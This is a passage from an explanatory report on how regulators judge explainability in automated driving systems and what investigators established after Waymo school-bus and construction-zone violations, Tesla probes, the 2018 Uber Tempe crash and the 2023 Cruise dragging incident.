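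Recorded images could still resolve many questions about an event. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specified camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the working party adopted a revised version that month. Such images might show the solid line, the truck and an oncoming car. But because they would start only 7 seconds before the event, they would not show that the truck had been standing there for 40 seconds, which could determine whether passing was "necessary".

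None of these published accounts of the framework lists a duty to explain an individual decision. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group consider whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, partly because it is hard to see how they make decisions. The proposal suggests that the existing text does not yet specifically address this problem.

### The EU's type-approval rules

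The EU has its own rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. The current, amended version dates from 24 March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to also add Regulation 185 to its approval system.

In the original text, point 1.3 of Annex II requires the system to comply with the traffic rules "of the country of operation". The applicant has to describe how it verified compliance, including the scenarios it chose, its methods, its results and their uncertainty. An approval authority or its technical service then assesses the system. A manufacturer that wants to operate in Germany and the Netherlands therefore has to handle both countries' rules on solid lines, but it can choose how to encode them.

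The regulation also sets part of the priority order among rules. Protecting human life has the highest priority, the lives of people outside the vehicle may not rank below those of people inside, and the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The order is less complete for everyday conflicts. Annex II requires the vehicle to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic and to obey traffic rules, but it does not rank these duties, which can conflict when the vehicle is behind a stopped truck.

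The section on recorded data mentions almost exactly the manoeuvre in question. The occurrences that the system must record include the start and end of an "intentional lane crossing". But the vehicle has to store these entries only if they fall within the 30 seconds before a collision, an emergency manoeuvre, an aborted lane change or a trigger from the vehicle's crash recorder. Suppose the car crosses the line at 10:00:00 and returns to its lane at 10:00:06. If it hits a cyclist at 10:00:20, it must store both entries. If nothing else happens, the manufacturer does not have to keep either, even if the crossing was illegal.

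The regulation lets a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, such as passing the truck. The vehicle must record its request and the operator's reply, and the 30-second condition does not apply to these records. An uneventful pass would therefore leave a compulsory record if a person approved it, but might not if the software decided alone.

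Each stored entry must include the time to within a second, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". This is the closest these rules come to requiring an explanation. The clause does not define what counts as a reason or include a test of whether the stated reason was the real one. An entry that gave "stationary vehicle ahead" might satisfy it whether the network had responded to the truck or copied the car in front. The required details also omit the type of line and the position of oncoming traffic, so the entry alone could not show that the crossing was lawful.

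### How the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to vehicles mostly through other laws. Article 2(2) exempts AI in products under vehicle type-approval law from most of the duties for high-risk systems. Article 109 requires the Commission to take those duties into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles under Regulation 2019/2144, which is the basis for Regulation 2022/1426. One of the duties, in Article 13, is to make a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output.

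The Act affects traffic management more directly, because Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A recital describes such components as ones that directly protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the system to function. A learned monitor for conflicting green lights would probably fit this description. A learned controller that only chooses among approved phases might not, because the junction cannot function without it and other equipment provides the protection.

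Article 86 of the Act creates a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but it excludes critical infrastructure, the category that contains road traffic. A driver whom a learned controller kept at a red light for ten minutes could not use it to demand an explanation. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

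### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so there is no federal approval stage at which an authority would review a safety case. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule specifically covered ADSs, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the draft global regulation, including its effect on innovation and any conflict with existing American standards. According to the notice, each country in the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of a global regulation, and a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

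NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. At a UN meeting in October 2026 it presented a list of possible chapters, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. The chapters include the safety case, data recording, remote assistance and "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws". Explanations do not appear in any chapter title. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027, and NHTSA plans to release drafts chapter by chapter.

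The chapter on multi-jurisdictional laws is relevant to the rule against crossing a solid line because American states such as Iowa and California word their exceptions for a blocked lane differently. So far NHTSA has proposed the topic but has not specified what a developer should show.

### Aviation's explainability objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sets objectives for explanations and separates them by audience. For engineers, authorities and investigators, the applicant identifies who needs explanations and what each group needs, then documents methods that provide it. The system must also record the data needed after a flight to explain its behaviour. For pilots and air traffic controllers, the explanation has to be clear, relevant, detailed enough for the situation and available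 in time to use.

The paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation (NPA 2025-07) on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would give its approach a more formal basis.

Only part of this approach would suit a driverless car. EASA's first two levels cover software that assists people or works in a team with them, so the user often has to decide whether to follow its advice, whereas nobody in a robotaxi has to approve the pass around the truck. The objectives for engineers and investigators transfer much more easily, particularly the duty to record the data needed to explain a decision later. A comparable duty for cars would require storing the detected line type, the truck's history and the filter's result for each crossing, including uneventful ones.

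### A safety case for the solid line

The technical standards that car makers use to build safety cases contain demands for explanations. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi and colleagues (2026) searched four of these standards for such demands. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, treats explainability as a safety-related property of AI and includes counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But the standards describe the required result without prescribing a method, so the researchers had to use their own judgement to turn the clauses into testable criteria.

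A safety case for the solid-line rule could start from this claim: in the city where it operates, the vehicle makes an unlawful crossing behind at most one in 50,000 stopped trucks. The argument is that a safety filter blocks every trajectory that breaks the formal rule, that the rule matches the law, and that the filter's inputs are accurate enough. The developer then needs evidence for each step:

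| Step in the argument | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The formula matches local law | Lawyers' review and their verdicts on test scenes | Whether a court would read "necessary" in the same way |
| The filter blocks every trajectory that breaks the formula | Formal proof and checked code | Whether the line, truck and oncoming car are where perception reports them |
| Perception is accurate enough | Test statistics | Accuracy in rare conditions or in scenes unlike the tests |
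| The learned parts respond to the right features | Counterfactual and concept tests | Whether they also respond to features nobody tested |
| The assumptions still hold on the road | Monitoring of crossings in service | Violations that the system itself misread and never logged |

Without the filter, the developer would need test statistics for the whole decision. By the earlier rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of unlawful crossings is below 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 stopped trucks with no unlawful crossing. With a proved filter, engineers can concentrate on testing its inputs. They can test the detection of solid lines on any street that has them, with or without a truck, which yields observations much faster. They would still need some tests behind trucks, because a truck can hide part of the line and the oncoming lane.

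Developers can run more trials in simulation, but their safety case must then also show that the simulator resembles the road closely enough. UN News reports that the UN rules set credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones.

Explanations of the learned parts are most useful for finding gaps in this argument. Suppose perception decides whether a truck is unloading or queueing, and the system has made no unlawful crossing behind 3,000 queueing trucks, which suggests an error rate below 1 in 1,000. A counterfactual test then shows that the network treats flashing hazard lights as a sign of unloading. If none of the 3,000 trucks had its hazard lights on, the tests provide no evidence about queueing trucks with flashing hazard lights. The filter would not help, since it relies on the same classification. The developer has to retrain the network or run new tests.

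If the counterfactual test had found nothing, the safety case would be only slightly stronger, because the network might depend on the truck's colour or the width of the street instead. An authority should therefore give much more weight to an explanation that exposes a fault than to one that looks reassuring.

### Judging outcomes or requiring insight

Some regulators and officials would rather judge how a system performs than how it reaches its decisions. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft global regulation's focus on performance instead of prescriptive requirements. Other road users benefit from fewer crashes, whether or not anyone understands the software. Authorities also license human drivers without examining how their brains make decisions. A detailed duty to explain could write today's methods into law, and it could reward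 fluent explanations that have little influence on how the vehicle drives.

Requiring driving systems to be fully readable could lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque network causes 8 serious crashes per 100 million miles and a fully readable planner causes 12. An authority that approved only the readable planner would accept four more serious crashes per 100 million miles to get better explanations.

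An authority seldom knows a system's crash rate when it has to decide whether to approve it. Even after two systems had each driven 100 million miles, a difference between 8 and 12 crashes could easily be due to chance. By then the developer would probably have changed the software many times, and the old figures might not apply to the new version. One flaw in a network can also affect every vehicle that runs it, whereas human drivers misjudge stopped trucks in different ways.

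Japan's October paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, argues that regulators need insight into how AI driving systems work. It acknowledges that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which lowers deployment costs. But it warns that people can see little of how these systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Without knowing the root cause, an authority cannot tell whether a fix for one bad crossing will prevent another.

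The Netherlands has proposed assessing the company that develops the AI instead of setting test procedures for particular AI products. Under its plan for an "AI management system", described by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would examine how a company handles data, trains and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. Model updates would not need new approvals. An update could therefore change the conditions under which a car crosses a solid line without any authority reviewing the change first, so authorities would rely heavily on the company's own checks.

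Authorities have the strongest case for requiring insight into how a system makes decisions when they have the least evidence about its outcomes, as with new software and rare situations. They can verify a counterfactual test by repeating it and a log of detected objects by comparing it with camera images, but a written reason is much harder to verify. Requiring repeatable tests and complete logs would therefore give authorities more evidence they can check than requiring written reasons, and the requirement would apply equally to hand-written and learned planners.

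The UN rules may still move in this direction. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's planned schedule allows until January 2028 for intermediate amendments and January 2029 for final ones. Japan wants the group to identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss possible requirements, and only then change the text.

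## What investigators could establish after traffic violations and crashes

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the bus moves off, its driver signals them to proceed or the lights stop flashing. An engineer could write this as an "until" formula without having to define a vague word such as "necessary". Waymo's cars still broke the rule repeatedly in Austin during the 2025/26 school year, and two federal agencies have been trying to find out why.

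### Nineteen buses and a recall

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025, after the incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that case but rates the likelihood of earlier ones as high, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email dated 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin that the city's school district had documented. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

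The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, although it had already updated the software in all of them.

### The wrong rule gave way

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves, Waymo describes a fault in the order of its software's rules. The software is meant to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. If it calculated that a car waiting for a bus might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, it could make the car drive on to clear the way.

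These features existed before the violations, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.

A simplified version has two rules, with "do not block a priority vehicle" ranked above "stay stopped for a school bus". As long as the software predicts that the bus will stay stopped, waiting satisfies both rules. If a new release predicts that the bus will pull out, waiting would break the higher-ranked rule, so the car drives on and breaks the lower one. The ranking was wrong from the start, but a test would reveal this only if it included a stopped bus that the software predicted would move.

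According to Waymo, the update stops the system from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped. This would correct the system's priorities as well as the prediction that revealed the problem with them.

### Counting violations after the update

Waymo installed the update gradually, between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, according to the district, five of the 19 incidents occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

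That doesn't establish that five updated cars passed buses. Some cars ran the old software until 17 November, and Waymo dates the last of 12 citations for this fault to 14 November. An investigator would need to know which version each car was running when it passed a bus. The 19 incidents also provide little evidence about the finished fix, since Topka's email cited them just a week after the rollout ended.

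Federal investigators are examining passes on 12 January, 14 January and 25 March 2026. These later incidents are better evidence because every recalled car had the update by then.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The incident of 12 January had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major American transport accidents, described it in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

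Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo has said that its updated software handles such situations better than people do, but human driving can be a low standard, as it was on this street.

The bus's cameras recorded the car stopping and then passing, but they could not have recorded its exchange with the assistant in Michigan. Without a record of that exchange, the incident would look just like the rule-order fault, in which a car stops for a bus and then leaves too early. An engineer might then have concluded that the November update had failed, even though correcting the rule order could not have prevented an assistant's mistake.

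The preliminary findings do not establish why the assistant answered "No", what images were available in Michigan, or whether the car had detected the flashing lights itself. If it had detected them, the design allowed one mistaken answer to override a correct observation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

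### The evidence NHTSA demanded

NHTSA can require a manufacturer to provide far more than a crash recorder stores. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, requires video from at least 30 seconds before to at least 30 seconds after each possible violation, along with video of any remote assistance. It also requires a synchronised display of the car's planned paths and the trajectories it predicted for other road users. This display is the crucial evidence for a rule-order fault because it could show whether the software expected the bus to move.

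In the letter, NHTSA also demands "a brief explanation" of the decisions that led to each violation. If the video does not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo must add views of the perception, planning or other elements that influenced the decision. NHTSA can use the video and any added views to check the explanation. It can fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond.

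Another question is how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to calculate how often the cars break the rule.

### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, which could lead to a new or wider recall.

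The fix may have helped even if most incidents happened after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the 36 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.7. If the fleet was growing, the rate per bus encounter would have fallen even more. The real figures could equally show no improvement.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations do not always lead to citations. For example, Waymo received no citation for the first event it traced to the ranking fault, on 22 September 2025. The company found that event through its own monitoring.

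### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the cars wrongly ranking other freeway hazards above the construction zone "and/or" failing to recognise the zone.

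That "and/or" combines two faults. Changing the rule order would fix a car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid a slow truck, but it would not help a car that doesn't recognise the zone, which needs better perception. Waymo's update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

Closed-lane incidents recurred in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries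 from these incidents, but Waymo was still working on a remedy.

The other recall filed that day came after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. As with the buses, stopping was easier than keeping track of the reason for the stop once it was out of view.

### Tesla's robotaxis and driver-assistance software

Much less is known about Tesla's cases. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition, supported by videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evaluation covers about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

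A video can show how fast a car was going, but not why it was speeding. The software may have missed the sign, lacked data on when the lower school-zone limit applies, or learned from human drivers who speed past schools. Investigators would need Tesla's internal records to determine which explanation is correct.

NHTSA's wider investigation, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, such as running red lights and entering opposing lanes. In December 2025 NHTSA was still requesting data from Tesla and had not identified a cause. In privately owned Teslas, the driver has to supervise the software, so investigators also have to establish whether the driver or the software was controlling the car and whether the driver had time to intervene.

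### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB investigators used detailed logs to reconstruct what the software had calculated at each moment, as described in their final report in 2019.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

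The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In effect, the software treated the rule that pedestrians should use crosswalks as a prediction of what they would do. ROAD-R avoided this mistake by leaving such a rule out of its requirements.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before acting. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. The company relied on the safety driver to intervene, but video from inside the car showed the driver looking down for much of the trip, and phone records showed that a television programme was streaming. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

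Uber later ran the recorded scene through its revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This tested the fix directly, but the revised software included several changes, so the test did not show which one mattered most.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

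The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data for an investigation that Cruise commissioned and found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact if it could, so the planner followed its instructions based on this error. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the system did not keep tracking them. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, but not when the system cannot locate the person the car hit.

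Cruise had video of the dragging, but its first written report to NHTSA left the dragging out. The company later admitted to submitting a false report. The records were good enough to show what happened, but the regulator initially depended on the company to describe them honestly.

### Locating the fault

| Case | Where the fault lay | Records that showed it | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
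| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Rule order, exposed by a change in prediction | Waymo's engineering analysis, summarised in its recall report | How many of the 19 Austin cases involved updated cars |
| Waymo, Austin, 12 January 2026 | A human: the remote assistant answered wrongly | Video, and the question and answer | Why the assistant erred, and what the car had detected |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones, 2026 | Perception, rule order or both | Waymo's recall report | Which fault caused which Bay Area incident, and why cars entered closed lanes again |
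| Tesla, school zones, 2026 | Not established | Videos submitted with the petition | Whether the cars recognised the active zones |
| Tesla, red lights and lanes, 2025 | Not established by December 2025 | Incident reports | The cause, and the supervising driver's part in each case |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Perception, a wrong assumption about pedestrians, a planned delay and a human | Software logs, in-car video and phone records | Whether correcting one software fault would have been enough |
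| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Perception, followed by a rule that did not suit the real situation | Camera video and software logs | How much of the woman's injury the dragging caused |

In the Waymo bus cases, the cars usually slowed or stopped, so their software contained some version of the rule requiring them to stop. The confirmed faults occurred because the software put another goal ahead of that rule or because a person supplied false information. Reading the rule would not have revealed either problem.

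### Testing a fix against the cause

A company could hide the school-bus fault by restoring the old prediction software. Cars would no longer pass buses, but the wrong ranking would remain, and a later change in prediction could make them do it again. To test the ranking, engineers could replay recorded encounters with the software set to treat the car as blocking the bus. If the ranking had been properly corrected, the car would stay stopped every time.

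That test would not cover the January incident. To test for that failure, engineers would replay encounters in which the cameras clearly detect flashing signals and insert the answer "No" from the remote assistant. If the car drove on, they would have to change how the system handles conflicting information or require a second check before the car may leave.

The construction-zone update needs at least two separate tests. One would test the ranking by giving the car a correctly recognised zone and a hazard in the open lane. The other would test recognition by using unusual arrangements of cones and signs with no other hazard. If engineers tested only complete scenes and counted how many cars stayed out of the zone, better recognition could raise the count even if the ranking was still wrong.

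Counting violations on the road is still necessary because engineers can design such tests only for causes they already know. The 12 January pass came nearly two months after Waymo updated every recalled car.
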